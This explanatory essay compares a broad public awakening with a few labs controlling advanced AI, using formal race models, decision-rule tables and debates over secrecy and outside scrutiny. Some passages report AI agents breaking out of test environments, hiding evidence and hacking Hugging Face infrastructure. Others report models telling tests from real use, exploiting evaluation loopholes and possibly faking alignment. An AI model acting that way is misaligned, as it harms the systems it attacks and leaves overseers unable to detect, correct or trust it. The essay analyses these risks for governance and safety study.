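# Broad public engagement or a few specialist developers: which makes advanced AI safer

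## The two paths and what separates them

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) carries risks that range from cyberattacks to a permanent loss of human control, and people who take those risks seriously disagree about who should handle them. Some want a public awakening, meaning the gradual spread of informed concern about AI risk among citizens, politicians, journalists and outside scientists. Others put more trust in concentrated development, in which a few organisations build the most capable AI and make the main safety decisions themselves. Both camps can want the same outcome but disagree about how to achieve it, and many arrangements lie between the two approaches.

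Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it has broken out of its test environment and hidden the evidence. In one version, only about forty people know, including the safety team, some security staff and the executives. They understand the model better than anyone else, they can switch it off the same afternoon, and many of them hold shares that will lose value if the launch is delayed. They retrain the model, restrict it or carry on, and nobody else hears of it. In the other version, a regulator also knows within days, university scientists examine the model, newspapers cover the story, and voters can punish a government that does nothing. This allows more people to spot mistakes in the company's reasoning, but also to misread the fault or exaggerate it.

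Something like this happened in summer 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) breached internal systems during testing and hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their incidents about a week apart and, as Fortune (2026) reported, paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. The public found out, but each company decided for itself how to respond. They did so again in August, when OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over possible critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic concluded within days that its own safeguards, if followed, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary.

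The AI safety field began close to the small-group path. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, its founders reasoned that a few very clever people with enough money and computing power could solve the problem quietly, and that political attention might set off a race. This approach persisted in the "inside game" that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes, in which advocates take safety jobs at the leading companies, or posts in government and think tanks where they can press for caution.

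### Terms

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Those humans may be the developers, the users, particular communities or society as a whole. A model could therefore follow its developer's wishes exactly and serve nobody else, which AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* counts as a form of misalignment when the creators are selfish or reckless. The same essay sorts alignment failures by whether the system tries to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Ordinary testing can find failures that the system doesn't conceal, but concealed failures are much harder to find and are the main reason people argue over how many examiners a model needs and who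 they should be.

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company or state project that builds AI at or near the highest existing capability. That level keeps rising, so a lab that stopped training new models would fall behind within months, even though its existing models would be no worse.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. This is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Bengio and colleagues define as a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in US federal usage (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026), though some agencies still write "AI" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes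 confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). A US government document on "super intelligence" may therefore be about ordinary AI, such as a chatbot on a government website.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains. A safety rule that takes effect only at public release would not apply to such a model, however capable it was.

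Openness is how much a developer discloses about a system, and it can take two very different forms. A company can publish what its model can do, what went wrong in testing and how it makes its decisions. It can also publish the model itself by releasing the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, and the developer cannot take them back. The AI Futures Project essay treats openness as a spectrum and proposes a point in the middle. The public would know what the newest systems can do. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models that a lab uses internally. They could also criticise the lab's safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to train or use. The lab would keep the weights secret. The essay concedes that some hostile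 actors would learn some things sooner.

### Knowing, building and deciding

Arguments for "broad" or "narrow" control of AI often treat three questions as one: who knows about the risks, who builds the systems, and who decides what level of risk is acceptable. The answer can be many people for one question and only a few for another.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an American executive order of June 2026, lets companies give the government early access to frontier models with advanced cyber abilities. Access is voluntary, and the order prohibits any reading of it as a licensing or clearance requirement, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. Officials may therefore learn that a model is dangerous, but the order gives them no power to refuse its release. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access to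 a lab, are in a similar position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants every frontier company to admit them. They would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess alignment, but his plan does not list a veto among their tasks.

One group can also build advanced AI while another makes decisions about it. The same essay argues for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capability advances so that safety work can keep up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but asks why the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. One can accept all of Amodei's technical claims and still want someone else to set the pace. Amodei may partly agree. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)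 notes his calls for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems before release, which would give the government a say in release decisions while the same developers kept building.

In the table below, each row differs from the one above it in a single column.

| Arrangement | Who knows the risks | Who builds | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, the wartime American atomic bomb programme | Narrow: some scientists, officers and officials | Narrow: one state project | Narrow: the president and a few advisers |
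| AI Futures Project's proposal for AGI | Wide: the public and thousands of researchers | Narrow: a few labs | Narrow: company leaders and some officials |
| Civil aviation | Wide: investigators publish accident reports | Narrow: a few makers of large airliners | Wide: regulators who answer to elected governments |
| Open-weight AI | Wide: anyone can download and test a model | Wide: many developers train or adapt models | Wide: each holder of the weights, separately |

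Knowledge listed as "narrow" is kept only from particular groups, and not always from the intended ones. According to the AI Futures Project essay, the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but failed to keep it from the Soviet Union. The last two rows are both wide in the right-hand column, but for opposite reasons. In aviation, many people share in one decision, and a regulator can ground a type of aircraft across a whole country. With open weights, everyone decides alone, so one careless user can do what all the others have declined to do.

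The table also shows that the two paths are not exact opposites. Public awakening by itself widens the first column. It changes what happens to a model only if the knowledge reaches or frightens people with the power to act. Concentrated development is narrow in the second and third columns but can be narrow or wide in the first, since a few labs could in principle make every important decision in full public view. The AI Futures Project proposes roughly this. It accepts that "the same tiny group of biased people" would still decide, but hopes that better-informed criticism would improve their decisions.

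### What "better" could mean

Most of the argument concerns catastrophe, so the obvious measure is which path makes one less likely. Bengio and colleagues define a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Amodei gives a nearer example, fearing that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Estimates like this are one person's judgement, but the comparison between the paths does not depend on the exact figure. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the danger depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. If he is right, the safer path is the one that improves those choices more.

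A second standard is the distribution of power. If a small group builds a superhuman system and alignment works, that is a success by the first standard. But the AI Futures Project essay argues that the group would plausibly hold unprecedented power and could, if it chose, direct the system to help it take over the US government. Someone who worries almost only about extinction might accept that danger for a modest gain in safety, but not someone who considers permanent rule by a few a catastrophe in itself.

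Delay also harms people. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He has a large commercial stake in this forecast, but even if it is far too optimistic, if AI brings any medical progress, a path that delays it by a decade would mean that people die who could have been saved. The same question arises with nuclear power and genetically modified crops, where critics say public scrutiny did more harm than good.

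The same policy can do well on one of the three standards and badly on another. A long halt might score well on preventing catastrophe and badly on delivering benefits. Releasing all model weights spreads power, but also the means of attack. Much of the disagreement between informed people probably comes from how they prioritize these standards, though they tend to present it as a dispute about facts.

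### Why the speed of concern matters

Public awakening is gradual by definition, and its pace affects how well governments can respond. Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma: if they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. Concern that builds over years eases this dilemma somewhat. It gives legislators time to hire staff who can read a safety case and to revise a weak first law, and it gives reporters time to learn to tell a serious incident from a publicity stunt. After a sudden shock, a government has to choose from existing proposals with the advisers it already has.

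Amodei (2026) argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that when the first wave of public worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices rose to the top, often through sensationalist social media accounts. He says they demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, and he thinks a backlash was inevitable. As an AI executive, he is not a neutral judge of his industry's critics. Still, a warning that seems to come to nothing does make the next one easier to dismiss.

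Scares can also change people's minds about AI risk. The forum essay *AI scares and changing public beliefs* gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot whose early hostile replies caused a media furore and seemed to persuade some sceptics. The essay describes such moments as opportunities that people concerned about AI safety could easily waste if they have not done the slow work of preparing for them. Concern can come too early to be useful, however. Amodei thinks that slowing AI in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

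Washington's attention to AI risk has lately changed abruptly. In February 2026, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), the dangers that obsessed the technology and business worlds hardly registered in the White House and Congress. Less than eight months later, after a summer of incidents, the president brought the heads of the industry together to sign a one-page safety accord. The change looks more like a reaction to alarm than the result of slow learning.

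### The position in December 2026

Of the handful of companies that lead the field, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the September accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads the text as making self-regulation Washington's official response, with outside evaluators and board oversight among its promised controls. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described internal models far more powerful than the public ones and hard to contain in tests. One such model, a research version of Anthropic's Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. None of the models had yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating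 whether to keep future frontier models in-house, while Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would bar labs from building a successor with any model that the public had not used for at least 90 days. Concern about AI is widespread. The UN human rights chief asked governments for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety, and AI became a central issue for American voters in the November midterm elections. Much of the voters' anger, though, was about electricity bills and jobs, and does not show informed concern about losing control of the technology.

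## How the number of developers and decision-makers changes the risk

The best argument for keeping advanced AI in a few hands is that competition discourages caution. When a developer spends six extra months testing a model, it alone loses customers and perhaps its lead. If the testing prevents a catastrophe, everyone benefits, including the competitors who used those months to catch up. Developers who all want a safe outcome can therefore push one another into risks that none of them would take alone, and each new entrant adds to the pressure. A sole developer would not face this pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the problem among the industry's market failures, since firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first.

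Researchers have been building formal models of this argument since at least 2013. In most of these models, adding competitors increases the danger. In several, though, the number matters less than what competitors can see of each other and what rules bind them.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much of the later work extends or responds to, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

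A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The ceiling µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is high, a team gains very little by skimping on safety. If µ is close to zero, dropping precautions is the only way to get ahead, and every team drops all of them.

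Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Take teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. Against that, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster depends on what the teams know:

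- If no team knows any capability, the chance is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en.
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). The chance of disaster is 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) for µ below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) above that.
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) for µ below e. For higher µ, one adds (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

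To illustrate the last formula, suppose two teams with enmity 1 have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.1, and both know these values. The leader sets its safety at 0.3, which gives it a score of 1.1. The other team could match that score only by taking no precautions, and its victory would then certainly cause a disaster, so it has no reason to try. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If the second team's capability were 0.5, the leader could set its safety at 0.9, and the risk would be 10%.

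Averaged over all possible capabilities, with µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the danger in this model, but adding teams can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against four others. Armstrong and colleagues treat this as a curiosity and recommend encouraging groups to merge.

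The model's more surprising result is that knowledge can increase the risk. A team that sees a rival right behind it knows that caution could lose it the lead, whereas a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting a corner would help. In every version of the model, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Full public knowledge is usually the most dangerous condition, though it can be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and µ are low. This complicates the case for openness as a way to make AI safer, because the benchmark scores that inform the public also inform competitors.

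But the model leaves out most of what broad involvement is supposed to contribute. Each team knows its exact chance of causing a disaster, so an outside examiner would have nothing to tell it. No regulators impose a minimum level of safety, and no voters demand one. A team that causes a disaster loses only its own prize, and the harm to everybody else doesn't affect its choices. The teams also choose only once, so none can watch a rival slow down and do the same. The model gives us good reason to fear racing, but we can't use it to judge whether outsiders would make a race better or worse.

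### What rivals can see

Later models relax some of these assumptions, and the finding about information then holds only in some cases. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the basic set-up for two states but adds luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state i beats state j is exp(m·kᵢ)/(exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)), where m measures how decisive a small lead is. When m is very large, the state with the higher k always wins, as in the 2013 model, and public knowledge can again be more dangerous than private knowledge. When m is smaller, below about 6 in the paper's illustration, private knowledge is more dangerous. This is because states compete less when they learn they are far apart, and those that learn they are close have less to gain from cutting corners on safety if luck may decide the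 race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States responded by rapidly building up to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the country might have avoided this risky strategy if both sides' capabilities had been public.

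Information is even more useful when rivals can react to it. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why. In its model, two firms advance a technology until they choose to stop for good, and the danger to both grows as the technology advances. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a definite limit, because at that point a firm knows that its rival will stop if it does. If firms learn this too slowly, stopping only gives the rival a lead, so both can end up racing indefinitely, which makes disaster certain.

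Fudenberg and Koh find that faster detection doesn't always help. When the firms only partly trust each other, faster detection can give each one a reason to wait until the other has stopped. Early stopping becomes a stable outcome again only when detection is faster still.

In a second model by the same two economists, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Firms race when the danger of outrunning safety research is low. When the danger is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, so expectations could determine which one the industry reaches. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal models until deployment, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" would have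 been such a hidden lead if the company had not disclosed it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries and finds that self-interest can favour a moratorium on superintelligence. In that model, the loser of a safe race receives 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. W plays much the same role as enmity in the 2013 model, so a country has less reason to gamble if it expects to live tolerably under a rival's lead.

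These results conflict less than they seem to. News that a rival is close behind can frighten a developer into cutting corners, especially if a small lead is enough to win, but evidence that the rival has actually slowed down makes it safer for the developer to slow down too. A disclosure rule that covered training pace and internal models would therefore do more to calm a race than a ranking of test scores.

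### Fewer labs or a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the choice between having fewer developers and placing binding constraints on all of them. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, but arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize.

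| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |

The percentages are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and fitted the rest of the model around them. The comparison between rows is more informative. Removing one of three racing labs lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while holding all three to a common pace lowers it by 69.

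Gan explains the gap with a hurdle, the amount of danger that another month of delay must remove before a lab will wait. For N racing labs the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the ordinary monthly loss from waiting, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs the hurdle is 8.3% a month. The loss from waiting accounts for 0.25 percentage points, another 0.5 arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 come from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule, only the 0.25 points for waiting remain.

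If N is 1, the formula also leaves only the 0.25, so a sole developer would choose the same slow pace as three labs under a common rule. It bears the whole danger to the industry and has no competitors to beat. The model therefore supports concentration, but a binding rule gives the same result without putting one company in charge. In both cases, the pace that Gan calls coordinated is the one that suits the labs best and ignores losses to the rest of the world, so a monopolist with only its own business at stake would still take risks that the public would refuse.

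Gan's rule must also be strict. A voluntary pledge would collapse, because each lab would gain by speeding up once the others had slowed. If the rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the risk falls only to 47%. Requiring every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5% leaves the risk at 54%, because the labs respond by racing faster, which cancels part of the gain. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, to leave the pace of the race unchanged.

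In the model, complete openness is an alternative to having few labs. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan points out that real releases come late, that labs would keep some work private and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. Complete openness would also need a degree of compliance that no industry has shown. The model covers only the danger of misalignment, so it omits the risk that people misuse what the labs publish.

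Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model an industry whose firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has become a bad bet for them. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a firm that drops out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. Yet one remedy the economists consider is adding another developer, a public project that puts safety before speed. Such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to behave more cautiously.

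### Launching alone, voting and blocking

Having more decision-makers can raise the risk even when none of them is competing selfishly. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine actors who all want what is best for everyone but disagree about what that is. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. One grazier, Thomas Austin, thought a few would do little harm and give him some hunting. He could release them however many of his neighbours would have judged better, and his rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

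The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful act to become more likely as the number of independent actors who can each do it alone increases. In the model, each actor estimates a project's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If p is the chance that one actor mistakes a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of N actors launches it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When the project's true value is one standard deviation of error below zero, a single actor launches it about 16% of the time, and at least one of four actors launches it about 50% of the time.

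Larger groups can also make better decisions. Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem shows that if each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. The vote follows the middle of the group and cancels out individual mistakes, but if anyone may act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

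Take 11 independent actors, each of whom misjudges a project 10% of the time, whether it is dangerous or safe.

| Decision rule | A dangerous project goes ahead | A safe project is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the 11 may launch | 69% | almost never |
| One actor decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| Majority vote of the 11 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Any one of the 11 may block | almost never | 69% |

"Almost never" means one time in 100 billion, which is the chance that all 11 actors independently make the same mistake. The actors are equally competent in every row, and only the rule changes. The rule also determines whether adding actors raises or lowers the risk. Going from three actors to 11 raises the chance of a dangerous launch from 27% to 69% if any one of them may launch, but lowers it from 2.8% to 0.03% if they vote. The argument that "more people should be involved" is therefore incomplete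 unless we know what those people may do.

The 0.03% depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose that a flawed test misleads all 11 actors at once 5% of the time, and that each actor also makes enough separate mistakes to keep its total error rate at 10%. The majority then approves a dangerous project 5% of the time, about 170 times as often as when errors are independent. Even a shared mistake that occurs only 1% of the time raises the figure to about 1%. If any one actor may launch, sharing some errors lowers the risk, from 69% to 48% in the 5% case, because there are fewer separate chances to go wrong. When the actors share all their errors, the risk is 10% under every rule, the same as with a single actor.

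The decision rule matters more than the number of decision-makers only if they judge at least partly independently. Eleven labs that train their models in similar ways and run the same safety tests are closer to one independent judge than to eleven. Similarity may also worsen the race to deploy. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms are more likely to deploy AI prematurely when their technologies are closely correlated. They also describe an opposite failure, in which firms hold back to learn from a rival's experiments at no cost.

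Who gets a vote also matters. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote among the actors able to carry out the project, but they note that people who judged it a bad idea may never have acquired the means to do it, which would leave mostly enthusiasts to vote. A vote among frontier developers would have the same bias. Including the public would correct it, but the voters might be less competent. If each of 11 voters is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 75% of the time, and a larger electorate with the same error rate would be wrong more often.

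At present, a frontier developer in the United States can decide by itself to train a more powerful model, which puts the industry in the top row of the table. A joint pause, by contrast, fails if any lab refuses to take part. Each additional developer therefore makes a reckless launch more likely and a pause less likely. The case for fewer developers is strongest under these rules, though a regulator or a binding vote would change this.

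Some writers doubt that the unilateralist's curse is a serious problem. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum essay, argues that it affects only actors who fail to allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues similarly calculated that actors who know the odds should go ahead only if a project looks clearly good, and that the margin they should demand nearly doubles when the number of actors rises from two to four. But they doubt that real people can do such calculations. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends the record of people who acted without permission. Bostrom and colleagues had themselves raised the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against leaking them.

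Ellsberg's case is a good argument for letting individuals reveal secrets, but it has little bearing on whether they should launch dangerous technology. Others can check an employee's mistaken warning about a model and reject it, but nobody can recall a model's weights after a company publishes them in the mistaken belief that the model is safe. It is therefore consistent to let any single employee warn the public but not let any single company decide to launch a model.

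### The race to the top

In the models so far, a developer's caution mostly helps its rivals. Amodei argues that caution can also spread. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a careful company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its openness about risks improves public oversight. Its good practices also attract talented people, which pressures competitors to match them. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence.

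He admits to a "real tension" in this strategy. A company can do more to push others to improve if it leads the field, but staying ahead also speeds up the field. He answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall, though he is judging his own company.

A leader's example may influence its rivals less than its lead does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race chose unsafe development when it offered a chance to recover from a disadvantage, even at substantial risk to themselves. Their choices also depended on what their rivals had done. These findings are suggestive at best, because they come from exploratory analyses of a simple game. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competing states, if the rivals are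 only moderately hostile or the state that is behind is weak, that state uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A careful leader therefore faces more danger from a strong, very hostile rival close behind it than from a distant one.

Even a leading lab's warnings can speed up a race. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. The company began helping defenders fix them, but it also showed competitors what it could build. OpenAI's chief executive called the announcement "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models both effects. A lab with proof of a dangerous capability can warn defenders, who then reduce the risk of an accident, but a competitor may take the warning as a sign that it is falling behind and rush its next project. In the model,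 labs with the most valuable leads lose the most when rivals speed up, so they keep quiet more often.

Ding nevertheless finds that voluntary warnings lower the risk of an accident if a lab gains nothing from them except fewer accidents, because it will then issue a warning only when the benefit to defenders outweighs the danger from a hastier rival. Outside rewards remove that guarantee. They lead to more warnings but make each one more likely to make a rival hurry. When a lab has little of its own to lose in an accident, a modest reward still does more good than harm, but a large one does not. This is a difficulty for Amodei's argument, in which outside rewards such as recruits, customers and good press are supposed to make responsible behaviour spread.

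UChicago Harris reports that in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to a slower and safer pace should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan's result is less encouraging because the response depends on the number of labs, N. When one lab slows slightly, its rivals follow only if the ratio of the prize to what each surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins is greater than N(N − 2). With two labs that threshold is zero, so the rival always slows. With three it is 3, which equals the ratio in Gan's baseline, so the rivals there don't react. With four it is 8, and rivals speed up if the ratio is lower. Larger slowdowns by one lab do slow the other two in the baseline, but only part of the way. One lab's restraint therefore works best when there are few labs, which is a further point in favour of few developers.

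Much also depends on what the leader is asking its rivals to copy. They can adopt a published safety technique with little sacrifice, and embedded evaluators reduce their privacy somewhat without slowing them much. Anthropic committed to such evaluators, and the White House accord then recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But a lab that copies a slowdown reduces its chance of winning the race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on whether even the safety measures that leading developers have adopted voluntarily work in the long run. Amodei no longer relies on example alone to slow development and is asking for laws that would bind every frontier company.

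## How outside scrutiny finds errors that developers miss

Unlike the teams in the 2013 race model, real developers don't know their exact chance of causing a disaster. They can wrongly believe that an AI system is safe, and they may be badly placed to notice the error because they chose the tests and share the assumptions behind them. One hope for a public awakening is that other people would notice such errors. Diffuse scrutiny is the examination of a technology by many people who neither build it nor answer to its builders. It has a long record in computer security, where researchers have measured some of its effects, but a short one in AI.

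### From access to repair

Outside scrutiny makes a system safer only if a whole chain of events takes place:

1. Outsiders get access to something in which the error shows.
2. Someone with the right skills spends time examining it.
3. That person recognises the error and can demonstrate it to a sceptic.
4. The finding reaches somebody who can change the system, ideally before it reaches anyone who would exploit it.
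5. That somebody makes the change.

The process of finding and fixing an error can fail at any step. A user who catches a chatbot giving dangerous advice may not be able to reproduce it, and the company may then ignore the complaint. An evaluator inside a lab may prove that a model is dangerous but have no power to delay its release.

Different errors also require different kinds of access:

| What an outsider can examine | Errors that could come to light | Who can examine it now |
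|---|---|---|
| A published risk report or safety case | Weak reasoning, missing evidence | Anyone, except for redacted parts |
| A released model, through ordinary use | Harmful answers, missing safeguards | Any user |
| An unreleased internal model | Dangerous abilities, before release | Selected evaluators |
| Training records, logs and staff | Hidden incidents and the causes of a fault | Embedded evaluators and a few invited investigators |
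| The weights | Clues in the model's internal workings | Anyone for open-weight models, otherwise very few outsiders |

Most outsiders have only the first two kinds of access. A handful of labs hold even the data on how people use released models, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges. Researchers can rely on the labs' published analyses, which often answer the labs' own questions, or on public datasets that overrepresent casual use. In a pilot, Anthropic let three research groups design their own studies of its usage data but collected the data itself.

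Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Outsiders who can only put questions to a model are badly equipped to find such a problem. Records of how the model behaved in training and in everyday internal use would help more, but developers have commercial reasons to keep those private. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management remained voluntary, so developers still largely decide what outsiders see.

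### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for wider scrutiny in an April 2025 AI Futures Project essay on secret AGI training. He guessed that frontier capabilities were typically announced three to nine months after they first existed. He expected leaders to keep AGI secret for longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down. Meanwhile, they would use it to build still more powerful systems. Secrecy would also become easier because AGI could do much of the research, so fewer people would need to know about it.

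A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the newest AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss. Kokotajlo lists some of the questions they would face. Should the AI always be honest? If it behaves well, could it be pretending? Should the company spend time and money on a redesign that might make the system's thoughts easier to monitor? He expects the White House to hesitate to consult many outside experts, because any of them could leak information.

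Kokotajlo thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned AI that the people in charge believe to be aligned. They would have a motive to believe they hadn't taken huge risks, and the AI might be faking good behaviour. He compares them to SpaceX's engineers, who can simulate a Starship rocket using well-understood laws of physics and have still seen it blow up repeatedly. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting which goals a neural network will acquire in training. The rocket engineers can also fix the fault and launch again, but an AI that hides its faults and has been trusted with enough power may not allow a second attempt.

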